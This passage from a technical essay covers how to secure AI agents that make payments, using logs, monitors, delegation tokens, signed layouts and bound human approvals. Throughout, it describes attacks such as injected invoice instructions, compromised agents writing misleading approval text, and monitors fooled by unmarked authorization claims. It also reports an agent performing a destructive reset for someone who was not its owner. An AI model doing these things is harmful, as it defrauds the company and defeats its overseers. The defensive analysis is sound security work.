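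The monitor reads every new entry under the director's number, finds the matching manifest, and sends her phone a summary with the supplier, amount and account number. If it can't find a manifest that matches the hash, it raises an alarm immediately. It should do this even if the signing site has a copy of the order, since a thief who had taken over her session would have used the same site. The monitor and its alerts also have to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that manages the director's inbox could delete a warning about its own payment.

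The log covers only orders that someone submits. A compromised harness could pay an invoice without an order, and the log would show no sign of it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing a log's completeness against a record that the agent does not write, and checking the log against a checkpoint that another party holds. Here the bank statement can serve as that record, and any payment on it without a logged order needs an explanation.

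### Delays and outages

Logging an order takes a few seconds, which hardly matters for an invoice. The director needs much longer to read an alert and react, so the alert is of little use if the harness pays immediately. The company could therefore hold any payment above 10,000 euros for two working hours after the order enters the log. The harness should count those hours from the time given by the log or timestamp service, not from the issue time in the manifest.

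Suppose a forged order enters the log at 14:00. The monitor checks every minute and alerts the director at 14:01, but she is in a meeting until 15:30. She then cancels the order, and the harness receives the cancellation before the payment is due at 16:00. If the hold also ran outside working hours, the thief could send the order late on a Friday evening and receive the money before she woke up.

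Cancellations can go into the same log. Nelson recommends that software check for them every 60 seconds in live systems and every 300 seconds in batch systems. Under his procedure, users must sign a cancellation with the same key that signed the original order. The director may no longer have that key if the thief took her device. Nelson also allows the agent's operator or a designated authority to cancel. The company could accept a cancellation from anyone in the register, since a false one, like a false hold, does little harm.

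If the log is down, new orders can't get receipts. Nelson applies his ban on overrides here too, so the software has to stop. The public Rekor service aims to be available 99.5% of the time, according to Sigstore's *Rekor Overview*, which allows for about 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. A second log can make this better or worse. If both logs were down 0.5% of the time, independently of each other, the effect would depend on the rule:

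| Rule in the harness | Time per month without new orders | What the monitor has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt from one log | 3.6 hours | That log |
| Receipt from either of two logs | About 1 minute | Both logs |
| Receipts from both logs | About 7 hours | At least one log |

Letting an agent accept an instruction that appears in either of two logs is convenient, but someone who has stolen a signing key will use the log that nobody is watching. If the instruction must appear in both, a monitor that misses one log can still find it in the other, but the agent will be interrupted more often.

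An emergency setting that let the harness skip the log would be worse than either, because an attacker could trigger it by taking the log offline. NVIDIA's release software stops with an error if its signing configuration is missing, instead of falling back to the older log. If the supplier can't wait, authorised staff can pay the invoice through the bank themselves.

### What the log reveals

A public log can still reveal private information when its entries are salted hashes. A competitor might notice that the company's orders had halved, and a thief could learn which hours the director works and when she goes on holiday. Birkholz and colleagues warn that someone who compares a log with related storage systems may also be able to work out the order in which people created, signed and uploaded files.

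The company can avoid much of this with a private log that only its principals and auditors can read. Outside witnesses can still protect the log, because they need only checkpoints and consistency proofs. They could work out how many orders the company had signed from the number of entries in each checkpoint, unless the company added dummy entries. But fewer people read a private log, so an outsider is less likely to notice something the company missed.

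Full records are more dangerous to keep. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log of an agent's work may include its task, its reasoning, personal data and details of its access credentials, which makes the log an attractive target. The company should keep the manifests and salts in a separate, restricted store. If it later has to erase an order, it can delete the manifest and every copy of the salt. The hash stays in the log and old proofs still work, but without the salt nobody can use the hash to test a guess about the order's contents.

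### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. An attacker with one of these certificates, its private key and the ability to intercept traffic could have impersonated the service to anyone whose device trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Android and software from Apple and Mozilla did not.

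All twelve certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until September 2025. Fina said it had issued them for internal tests and had entered the wrong address. It had already revoked nine of them, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused any of the twelve.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to spot them. It runs Certificate Transparency logs of its own, along with a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates. In its own account, Cloudflare gives three reasons for the failure:

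1. Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to a numerical address instead of a name.
2. It had too little filtering, and its staff could not keep up with the number of legitimate certificates by hand.
3. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

Warnings from outside also failed to reach the right team at first. Someone posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September. Cloudflare received private reports on 2 September and early on 3 September, but misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list later that morning reached the right team, which replied within 34 minutes. Fina revoked the remaining certificates the next day.

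Cloudflare also calls the detection lucky. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't require a certificate to be in a log, so the certificates would have worked just as well if Fina hadn't logged them. When the harness refuses unlogged orders, detection no longer depends on that luck.

The three internal failures could easily recur at the purchasing company. The director's monitor might cover her employee number but miss a service account that can also order payments. It might send the accounts team hundreds of alerts a week about routine purchase orders, until someone turns them off. For the ordering system, the monitor should compare each entry with the purchase requests that staff have approved and report only entries that don't match. Someone also has to be responsible for answering alerts, including when the director is away.

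Cloudflare had more than eighteen months to find the first certificate and suffered no known harm, whereas the purchasing company would have only two hours. A log lets the director detect the forged order if someone reads it, but it doesn't prevent the payment.

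## Passing authority to other agents and tools

Suppose the company now splits the work among three agents. The purchasing agent still receives the finance director's order to pay 48,000 euros, but it asks a records agent to update the supplier's record and a payment agent to send the money. The payment agent has no contact with the director and gets only the purchasing agent's message. A hidden instruction in an invoice could have produced the same message.

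The payment order shown earlier forbade delegation, so the director would have to sign a new order that permits it and names the agents that may take part.

### What each agent needs to receive

If the payment agent's harness checks only the purchasing agent's signature, it learns who sent the request but not whether the director ordered the payment. If it checks only the director's order, it learns that she ordered a payment but not who is presenting the order now. It needs both, so the purchasing agent sends two things:

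1. The director's signed order, with its salt and log receipt.
2. A signed handover, which names the receiving agent, the task, its limits and its expiry, and includes the hash of the order.

The company adds the purchasing agent's public key to its register so that the harness can check the handover. For the two agents, the contents would look like this:

| | Records agent | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
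| Task | Mark invoice INV-8841 as approved for payment | Pay 48,000 euros to the account ending in 17 |
| Original order | The director's payment order | The director's payment order |
| Limits in the handover | May change this invoice's status | May make one payment for this invoice |
| Response to a request for new bank details | Refuses without an order from the head of procurement | Refuses, because the handover covers only a payment |

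If the payment agent passes part of its task to a fourth agent, it adds its own handover, which includes the hash of the one it received. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) explains that signatures are enough to expose impersonation and altered messages, but an auditor can reconstruct who delegated what only if each task is tied to the one before it.

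Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, tested a chain in which agents for a patient, a hospital and an insurer handled a reimbursement claim. Their checks stopped 14 of 15 attacks. In the remaining attack, the researchers expanded the permissions that the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent, adding permission to approve the claim. The check covered only the order of the participants and the final destination, so it missed the extra permission. The researchers tested this check in isolation, and an outsider without the agents' secret key could not have used the gap to get a claim through.

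A second experiment exposed a more serious weakness. The agents protected the record of the original authority with a shared secret key, which lets anyone who can check a record also create one. The hospital's agent raised the limit from 120 to 9,000 euros, recalculated the protection and passed the checks. The director's public-key signature doesn't have this weakness.

### Human Delegation Provenance

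The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) stores a chain of delegation in a token, a small signed file that travels with the task (Dalugoda, 2026). The token records who authorised the task, what they asked for and the session in which they asked. Each agent then adds a record, called a hop, with its name, the time and a summary of what it is doing.

For the director's payment, the token would grow as follows:

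1. The company's signing site acts as the issuer. It signs the director's name, her request and the session details, which produces the root signature r.
2. The purchasing agent adds hop h₁, with a signature s₁ over r and h₁.
3. The payment agent adds hop h₂, with a signature s₂ over r, h₁, s₁ and h₂.

Since each signature covers everything before it, anyone who changes h₁ invalidates both s₁ and s₂. In the March 2026 version, a verifier checks the token's version, expiry, root signature, hop numbering, hop signatures, maximum length and session, in that order. It needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time, so it can work offline. Dalugoda estimates that checking ten hops takes less than two milliseconds. However, an offline verifier can't detect that the director cancelled the order a minute ago.

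HDP's version 0.1 uses the issuer's key for every hop signature, so the signature on h₂ shows that the issuer recorded the hop but not that the payment agent produced it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2. Verification also doesn't check whether the summaries agents write are true. If an injected instruction makes the payment agent send money to a thief and record "paid the supplier", the token will still verify.

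*Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026) narrowed the protocol's purpose in an October 2026 revision. The revised specification forbids services from using a token in any access decision. A missing or invalid token should be reported to an auditor, but the service must not refuse the action because of it. Dalugoda argues that a second system able to refuse requests gives attackers another target, and that the main system may not handle the second system's refusals properly. The revision also removes the expiry and session checks. It treats completeness as a separate matter, because someone can remove the last hops without invalidating the signatures on the earlier ones.

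HDP can therefore help the company work out afterwards where a task went wrong, but the company needs something else to stop the 48,000 euros from leaving. HDP can help even when every agent stayed within its authority but the task drifted, which Dalugoda compares to an intern who goes out for a coffee and returns with a bag of beans.

### Narrowing permissions at each step

A capability token is a signed permission that a service can check before it acts. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), an agent may pass on part of its permission but can't add to it, and the software treats a request for more as malformed. The verifier starts with the newest token and works back to the original. At each step it checks the delegator's signature, whether the permission stays within the limits of the one it came from, and whether anyone has revoked it. Rules also set which types of agent may delegate to which, and how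 many times.

These checks add little data or delay. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, measured 340 to 380 bytes for each delegation and less than a millisecond to verify a chain of five. In a test with several agents, the design accounted for 0.086% of the total delay.

A valid delegation doesn't settle whether a particular request may go ahead. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, point out that the answer can still depend on the resource, the circumstances, the time and the current version of the policy. The authenticated prompts of Rajagopalan and Rao combine the permission from the original request with the policies of the tool and the company. Each prompt has this form:

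```
P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)
σ = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), agent's private key)
```

When an agent derives a new prompt from an old one, the new prompt carries the text, identifier and signature of both its parent and the root, which is the first prompt in the chain. The parent shows which task the new prompt came from, and the root preserves the user's original request. Because a prompt carries only these two earlier prompts, it stays about the same size however long the chain gets. But a tool that receives the fourth prompt gets only the first and third with it, and has to find the second elsewhere to check the whole chain.

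A policy consists of a set of allowed actions A, a set of denied actions D, and constraints C such as a maximum amount. A derived prompt may do something only if the parent, the tool and the company all allow it and none of them denies it:

```
A = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_company
D = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_company
C = the strictest of the three sets of constraints
```

Here is the calculation for the payment agent's task:

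| Policy | Allowed | Denied | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director's order | Pay INV-8841; mark it as paid; read supplier S-2207's record | Changes to bank details | Up to 48,000 euros, before 17:00 |
| Payment tool | Pay or refund any invoice; read any supplier's record | Payments in cash | Up to 100,000 euros |
| Company | Pay, refund or mark any invoice; read any supplier's record | Access to payroll | Up to 50,000 euros |
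| **Payment task** | Pay INV-8841; read S-2207's record | Changes to bank details; payments in cash; access to payroll | Up to 48,000 euros, before 17:00 |

The tool could issue refunds, but the director's order didn't allow them, so refunds are excluded. If hidden text in the invoice makes the payment agent ask to change bank details, the request fails because the director's denial still applies.

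Rajagopalan and Rao prove four theorems about such chains, all of which follow almost directly from the definitions. Let π(P) be the set of actions that prompt P permits, meaning those that are in A, are not in D and satisfy C. The first theorem is that π(child) ⊆ π(parent) over any number of steps, because from parent to child A can only lose members, D can only gain them, and C can only become stricter. The second is that a denial lasts for the rest of the chain, because each child's D is a union that includes its parent's D. The third is that no chain exceeds the maximum length, because the software counts the steps and rejects longer chains. The fourth applies the second to the root, so no descendant can do anything the original prompt denied.

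These results hold however badly the model behaves, as long as the software calculates the policies this way. They limit what a derived task may do, but don't show that it serves the original purpose. Under the policy in the table, the payment agent could pay 480 euros of the invoice and another agent could mark it as paid in full. The theorems also compare each task only with its ancestors, not with other tasks from the same parent. Two payment agents could each receive permission to pay up to 48,000 euros and together pay 96,000, unless they share one record of used orders.

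Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that their design can't prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds. They offer an optional check in which a language model scores how far a task has drifted from the root request, but they treat the score as advice because a model produces it. The results also depend on someone having written the policies. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) say in *Authenticated Workflows* that a missing policy adds no constraints, so without one for the payment tool, the second row of the table would disappear.

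The agent signs every prompt, including the root, with its own key. If a forged email deceived the purchasing agent, the agent would create and sign a root prompt in the director's name, and every later prompt would link correctly back to it. The company should therefore use the director's signed manifest as the root. The published checking algorithm also combines the policy in the agent's signed request with the tool's and the company's policies, but doesn't compare the request's policy with the parent's. An agent that misused its key could claim more than the director had allowed, so the payment agent's harness should recalculate the policy from her order.

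The evaluation of authenticated prompts covers 24 attack variants in six categories, such as injected instructions, replayed prompts and chains of harmless-looking tool calls. Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system detected all of them without false alarms, but leave the full details of the evaluation to a later version. Their companion paper, *Authenticated Workflows*, reports the same result on 174 test cases for the wider platform. The tests suggest that the software applies its rules correctly, but they are weaker evidence that a company could write rules that stop every harmful payment and allow ordinary ones.

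### Signed steps and permitted sequences

Suppose every agent signs its work, and the payment agent receives an order with three valid signatures. Those signatures would not show whether every signer was authorized to handle payments, or whether the purchasing agent skipped having the records agent check the account number against the one on file.

Software developers face a similar problem when code passes through several systems before release. The in-toto framework checks this process against a signed file called a layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign each one, and rules for their input and output files. Whoever performs a step signs a record of it. According to DevGuard's *The In-Toto Framework*, verification fails if someone skips a step, the wrong person performs it, or a file changes between steps.

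For the supplier payment, the manager responsible for the agents could sign a layout like this:

1. The harness verifies the director's order.
2. The purchasing agent matches the invoice to a purchase.
3. The records agent confirms the account number on file.
4. The payment agent submits the payment.

Each agent would sign the hash of what it received and the hash of what it passed on. Without a valid record for step 3, the payment would stop. This approach suits routine work better than open-ended tasks, in which agents choose their steps as they go. The layout also has to be sensible, and in-toto's specification leaves that to the project's owner. The owner may write a layout with no code review.

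Hashes can show that data did not change between two steps, but some steps are supposed to change it. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives a payment example. A gateway approves a transfer to a merchant identified by an alias in the order. Another program, the adapter, replaces the alias with a bank account number and signs the result. An attacker who controls the adapter can insert their own account number, and the signature will still be valid and the tool will still be the approved one. If the system then issues a permit for the exact payment, the permit covers the attacker's account.

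The director's manifest avoids this gap because it includes the account number. A standing instruction to pay "approved suppliers" still has the gap, because some program has to look up each account later. Zheng and Yang require the adapter to attach a separately signed statement from a trusted directory, linking the alias to the account. The verifier checks this statement and confirms that the program was allowed to perform that stage. It then issues a single-use permit, which the payment service checks again just before it pays.

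They tested the design with 32 types of fault in four kinds of work, including payments and email. With 20 versions of each, there were 2,560 attacks:

| Checks in place | Attacks that caused harm |
|---|---|
| Only approved tools may run | 100% |
| A gateway applies the company's policy | 96.9% |
| A permit covers the exact final action | 81.3% |
| A policy gateway that also checks data sources, plus a permit for the final action | 65.6% |
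| CONTINUITY's full chain | 0% |

The full design also completed all 700 harmless tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for further checks. Zheng and Yang, who work for the security company ZAST.AI, designed both the faults and the weaker systems. They ran no language model and instead inserted the harmful requests directly, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The results therefore show that the software catches the faults it was built for, but they don't predict how often real attacks would succeed.

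CONTINUITY also relies on the directory's records being correct. If a thief has already changed the supplier's record, the directory will sign a statement with the thief's account number, and the rest of the chain will pass it on unchanged.

### How an unverified claim loses its warning

Agents often pass each other summaries instead of full records. The purchasing agent might write, "A message in the director's name says she authorised this change, but nobody has verified it." A second agent might shorten this to "The director authorised this change." The next agent then no longer receives the warning, even though nobody has inserted a false instruction.

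Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured the effect on 11 models that acted as safety monitors and had to approve or refuse an action. The test used 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with verified authorization, and 16 safe ones. For each action, Hu kept the claim "this action is authorized" the same and changed only whether the note marked it as another agent's unverified assertion. These are the average approval rates for the risky actions in five of the models:

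| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Same claim, no mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |

The first four monitors responded to the warning and were much less cautious without it. Mistral-7B approved everything that came with a claim, whether or not the claim was marked. Most of the 11 monitors were small open models, so stronger ones may do better.

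Ordinary processing removed the warning even without an attacker. Models that summarised notes dropped it in 10% to 13% of cases, and models that compressed notes for later use as memory dropped it in 36% to 90%. Hu then ran the whole chain, in which one model summarised, another compressed and a third decided. The three monitors tested approved at most 5% of risky actions when the warning was intact, but 57% to 81% after the chain had processed the notes.

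A better summariser kept the wording of the warning in 98% of cases, but monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky actions. The summaries often stated the authorization as the main point and moved the warning to the end, where it was no longer clearly attached to the claim. Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims worked for two Qwen models, but it made a smaller one worse and led Llama-3.1-8B to refuse many legitimate requests.

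Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim and having the monitor read it directly, but didn't build or test such a system. In the company's scheme, the agents would pass on the order's identifier, and each harness would look up whether the director's signature was valid.

### Coordinators that trust a label

The purchasing agent also has to decide which agents to ask and whose answer to accept. The software usually shows it a short description of each agent, such as the name of its model. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how these labels affect a coordinating agent. Each of their 1,890 tasks gave the coordinator four helpers, one of which had a risky goal, such as following the instructions in a poisoned file. They ran the tasks on 16 systems, built from eight models and three harnesses, and got 27,826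 valid runs.

When labels correctly told the coordinator which helpers belonged to its own model family, it obtained the risky helper's answer in 25.9% of tasks. When the labels were reversed, it did so in 74.6%. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the set of models behind them also changed in some of the paper's comparisons.

The coordinator often acted on a risky answer even when another helper contradicted it. This happened in 72.0% of such runs on average, ranging from 48% to 100% across the systems. When the coordinator consulted all four helpers and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%. A language model scored the runs, and its judgements agreed fairly well with those of experts on a sample of 96.

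The company might respond by giving every agent a verified identity. Mao and colleagues tried this with one coordinator, Minimax-M3, by telling it that the labels were genuine. The final harm score rose in all three harnesses, from 17.6 to 24.1 in one, from 20.6 to 23.4 in another, and by only 0.2 in the third. Proof of identity may have made the risky helper's advice more persuasive, although it was no evidence that the advice was sound.

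Hiding the labels helped more consistently, improving 20 of 24 measurements across the three harnesses, but final harm still rose slightly in two harnesses. Forcing a check before any action had mixed results and worked worst in the harness that returned the fewest answers to the coordinator. When all four helpers answered and one contradicted the risky advice, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the coordinator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course afterwards.

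The purchasing company still needs verified keys for its agents, because otherwise anyone could pose as the payment agent. But the harness can check those keys itself and show the purchasing agent's model only neutral names, such as "agent A" and "agent B". If the records agent reports that the account number doesn't match the one on file, the harness should stop the payment, regardless of how the purchasing agent interprets the report.

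## Confirming an instruction over a second channel

Someone has to find out what the finance director wants when the harness stops a payment because two account numbers don't match, when an unsigned message arrives in her name, or when the purchasing agent proposes a payment of its own under a standing instruction. If the agent asks her, it both writes the question and reports the answer, and a deceived agent may get either one wrong.

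In an October 2026 paper on how agents obtain approval, Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for a sound confirmation. An attacker who controls the agent must not be able to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action that will run. Suppose the director gets a text message that reads "Approve the supplier payment?" Even if the agent has no access to her phone, this fails the second condition, because her yes could apply to a payment of 480 euros or one of 48,000.

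Approval binding means that an approval is valid only for the exact action the approver was asked to approve. It needs a trusted display, a screen whose content comes from the action itself through code the agent cannot influence. Without one, the director could see one payment on her screen while her approval applied to another.

Companies had this problem before they used agents. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the company ChainIT, describes staff who approve payments on a screen that doesn't match the file the bank later receives. In another example, someone approves an invoice, the receiving account changes, and the company sends the transfer to the new account.

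### Payment codes tied to an amount and a payee

European law already requires approval binding for many online payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for strong customer authentication, in which payers identify themselves with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have, and a physical trait such as a fingerprint. The check produces an authentication code. For remote payments, the bank must also link the code to the transaction, which the regulation calls dynamic linking:

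1. The payer sees the amount and the payee.
2. The code is specific to the amount and payee that the payer agreed to.
3. The bank accepts the code only for that amount and payee.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

If the director approves 48,000 euros for the supplier and someone then substitutes another payee, her code stops working. The bank must not accept a code twice, and it must protect the information on her screen from tampering. It must also ensure that a breach of one element, such as her password, doesn't make the others unreliable. This last rule resembles the condition that an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval.

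The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology. Its recitals, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), mention one-time passwords and digital signatures as options. The European Banking Authority, or EBA, has confirmed that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code. A bank could, for example, calculate it from a secret key k:

```
code = MAC(k, amount ‖ payee ‖ transaction number)
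```

Here MAC is a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without k. If the payee changes, the bank computes a different code, which doesn't match the one the director entered.

For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. One batch file might contain thousands of account numbers, as someone noted in a question to the EBA. As written, the rule also doesn't tie each payee to a particular amount. If a batch pays 48,000 euros to the supplier and 480 to a courier, someone could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the list of payees. A company that approves batches should therefore link the approval to a hash of the whole file.

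These rules apply to banks and other payment providers, so they don't cover every step inside the company. A payer needs strong authentication to change a list of trusted payees at the bank, and the bank may then skip it for payments to anyone on the list. The supplier records in the company's accounting system aren't such a list, so the law doesn't require anyone to confirm a new account number there. Banks may also skip strong authentication for companies that use dedicated business payment systems, if the authorities are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. If an agent sends payments through such a system, the director might never receive a code.

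The EU is replacing its payment rules. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 and that Parliament still had to vote. Strong authentication under the new rules must not depend solely on a smartphone, according to *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

### Backchannel authentication, message by message

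Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a program ask for a person's approval on a separate device, usually their phone. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) is the specification, issued by the OpenID Foundation, which publishes standards for online login. The foundation's *Financial-grade API* adapts CIBA for financial services.

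Some vendor pages misidentify the CIBA standard. WorkOS's *How to add human approval to async AI agent actions* (2026) calls it "RFC 9126" and tells developers to check that their login server supports that RFC. RFC 9126 is actually *OAuth 2.0 Pushed Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Campbell and colleagues, which covers how a program submits the details of a login request. A server could support RFC 9126 and still have no way to reach the director's phone.

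Suppose an unsigned message in the director's name asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice of 48,000 euros into the account on file. The message isn't a valid order, but the company can treat it as a reason to ask her. The gateway should send the request, because the agent could be compromised. It contacts the company's login provider, and the first two messages look like this, with long values shortened:

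```
Gateway to provider
  scope              openid payments
  login_hint         employee-1042
  binding_message    K7QF
  requested_expiry   300

Provider to gateway
  auth_req_id        9f2c...e1
  expires_in         300
  interval           5
```

The scope states what kind of access the gateway wants, and the login hint identifies the director. The binding message is a short text for her to read. The gateway also proves its own identity, preferably with a key pair. The provider replies with a request number that is too long to guess, the number of seconds until it expires, and how long the gateway must wait between enquiries. The rest runs as follows:

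1. The provider contacts the director's phone. She logs in there and approves or declines.
2. The gateway asks the provider for the result every five seconds. Until she decides, the provider answers "authorization_pending". If it answers "slow_down", the gateway must add at least five seconds to the interval.
3. If she declines, the gateway gets "access_denied". If she doesn't respond in time, it gets "expired_token". In both cases it pays nothing.
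4. If she approves, the gateway gets an access token, which is a credential for the payment service, and an ID token, which identifies her. The request number stops working.
5. The gateway presents the access token to the payment service and submits the payment.

This is CIBA's poll mode. In ping mode, the provider notifies the gateway when a result is ready, and the gateway collects it. In push mode, the provider sends the tokens directly to the gateway, and the ID token contains hashes that let the gateway detect tampering. WorkOS advises developers to treat a refusal as final and not to repeat an expired request automatically, because the circumstances may have changed.

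CIBA can prevent the agent from approving its own payment request, but it doesn't ensure that the approval covers the exact payment. The specification's examples include a customer at a bank counter and a shopper at a payment terminal. The binding message appears on both the terminal and the customer's phone, so the customer can check that the two match. If an agent requests a payment while the director is at lunch, she has no second screen to check against her phone.

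Developers of agents therefore tend to use the binding message to describe the action being approved. In WorkOS's example, it reads "Approve refund of $240 to order #8821". In the sample code in Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, the agent's own application writes the text. If the agent controls the description, it can ask for approval of one action and then carry out another. This weakens the argument by Auth0, which sells login software, that a compromised agent can't carry out sensitive actions without human approval.

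The access token is no more specific. In WorkOS's example, it permits changes to payments in general, and the program sends the order number and amount separately. WorkOS says the payment service should reject the token for any other operation, but the basic CIBA messages don't give the service the approved amount or payee. The token is also a bearer token, so anyone who holds it can use it. The provider may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for more access tokens without asking the person again.

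Kodathala and colleagues mention Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that can carry the details of an action. The requesting program still supplies those details, and the result is still a bearer token without the person's signature over the amount and payee.

The company can fix much of this in its gateway. The gateway should store the payment before asking the director to approve it, write the description from the stored payment, and share the access token with nothing else. After she approves, it should submit only the stored payment. The provider should issue no refresh tokens for payments. The company would then have its own record of what she approved, but a bank or court would have to trust that record.

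CIBA also has an optional user code, a secret that the director must give the requesting program before the provider will contact her phone. This prevents strangers from sending her requests. The code doesn't suit an agent that works unattended, because the program isn't allowed to store it and the director isn't there to enter it.

### Five ways to ask the director

Auth0's *Asynchronous authorization* describes consent on a trusted device, such as a phone, that is separate from the one where the person started the agent. The CIBA specification leaves the choice of channel to the provider, and WorkOS considers an email with links to approve or deny an acceptable minimum. The channel makes a large difference to what a compromised agent can do:

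| Method | Can a compromised agent produce the approval? | Does it cover the exact payment? | Evidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the agent's chat | Yes | No | A chat record the agent may be able to change |
| Code sent by email | Yes, if it can read her email or she gives it the code | No, unless the code depends on the payment | A record that someone entered the code |
| Push notification | No, if it can't reach her phone or login | Only if the gateway writes the text and pays what it stored | The provider's and gateway's records |
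| Call to a number on file | No, if a colleague makes the call and records the result | Only if the colleague checks the account and amount against the gateway's record | The colleague's note |
| Passkey signature over the payment's hash | No, if it can't reach the device that holds the key | Yes | A signature that anyone with her public key can check |

A chat reply is weak confirmation even if the agent asks more than once. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from the Discord experiment in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then checked again. Both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner.

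An ordinary emailed code approves whatever action is waiting. If the director types it into the agent's chat to approve a payment of 480 euros, a compromised agent can use it to approve one of 48,000 euros instead. A bank's dynamically linked code prevents this because the bank calculates it from the payment details.

A call to the director is slower and leaves weaker evidence than a signature, but she can ask questions and say if she doesn't recognize the invoice. A colleague who calls the supplier about a new bank account should ask the supplier to state the account number, because a supplier in a hurry may just agree if the colleague reads it out first.

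A passkey signature gives the strongest evidence of which payment the director approved, provided the signing page showed her the right one.

### Seven properties of a sound approval

Kodathala and colleagues divide their two conditions into seven properties. For the 48,000-euro payment, they mean the following:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Agent independence | The agent can't read, forge, give or reuse the director's approval, or cover up what she sees |
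| Effect binding | Her signature covers the hash of the payment that runs |
| Freshness and single use | The approval expires and permits one payment |
| Trusted rendering | Trusted code builds her screen from the payment, apart from a box marked as the agent's explanation, and different payments look different |
| Non-repudiation | Anyone with her public key can verify that her device signed the hash |
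| Scope integrity | If she also approves similar payments in advance, they can differ only in the ways and within the limits she signed |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't get approval by asking over and over |

The researchers wrote twelve attacks, each aimed at what the approver sees, what the device signs, or what runs afterwards. They tested the attacks on three existing designs, using local copies and made-up data.

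AP2, Google's payment protocol, rejected every attack tested on the link between approval and payment. Its sample approval screen was weaker because two different payees could look the same on it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit was the strongest of the three. It blocked any action that changed after approval, but relied on the surrounding software to limit the number of requests.

The tests also covered the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server can send the user a form with a question, and the tested software passed on the server's text unchanged. Two payments to different accounts, one of 10 and one of 10,000, produced identical forms. The MCP specification already directs sensitive requests to a different mode. Across the designs, most of the successful attacks affected what the approver sees, so a company that tests only whether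 signatures verify would miss them.

### How ten agent runtimes handle approvals

A runtime is the software framework on which developers build an agent, and it provides much of the harness. Most runtimes can pause an agent until someone approves its next action. Kodathala and colleagues assessed ten runtimes. They tested nine with a stand-in for the language model, so that the results wouldn't depend on a model's behaviour, and assessed the tenth, OpenClaw, from its released code.

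| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Can the action change after approval? | Of eight approval steps they could measure, three prevented it, one did so partly and four did not |
| Does each approval permit only one action? | Two of seven asked again every time; in the other five, an approved action could run twice in some circumstances |
| Does the runtime limit the number of requests? | None of the seven they could measure did |
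| Can an outsider verify the approval? | No runtime produced a signed record that would allow this |

Three approval steps kept the action fixed: those in OpenAI's Agents SDK, AutoGen's code approval and the MCP software kit. In five runtimes, one model turn could create 20 pending requests. Most runtimes stored an approval as an unsigned value in the agent's saved state, so an auditor would have to trust whoever controlled that state.

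The researchers based the finding about outside verification on reading the runtimes' interfaces and didn't test it experimentally. They also didn't measure whether the approval code in these runtimes is independent of the agent. That code runs in the agent's own process, which the study assumes an attacker controls, so it can't be independent under that assumption.

The audit covers what developers get by default. A careful team can store approvals with one-time numbers, resume paused agents only from a trusted service and build its own approval screen. The researchers wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but didn't run them, so the study doesn't show how those products perform. An earlier report had linked a flaw in one framework to a range of versions, and the researchers also found it in later ones, which suggests that a company should test the version it uses.

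### A gateway that shows and signs the exact action

The researchers built a gateway called Agent Step-Up (ASU) to compare with the existing designs. They say that its cryptography isn't new and that other projects had already published the main idea. If the company used it, the 48,000-euro payment would proceed like this:

1. The agent asks the gateway to make the payment and may attach an explanation.
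2. The gateway converts the request into a fixed description Δ, which includes the account, amount, requester and expiry but not the explanation.
3. It computes the hash h = H(JCS(Δ)), where JCS is the RFC 8785 encoding that the director's manifests also use.
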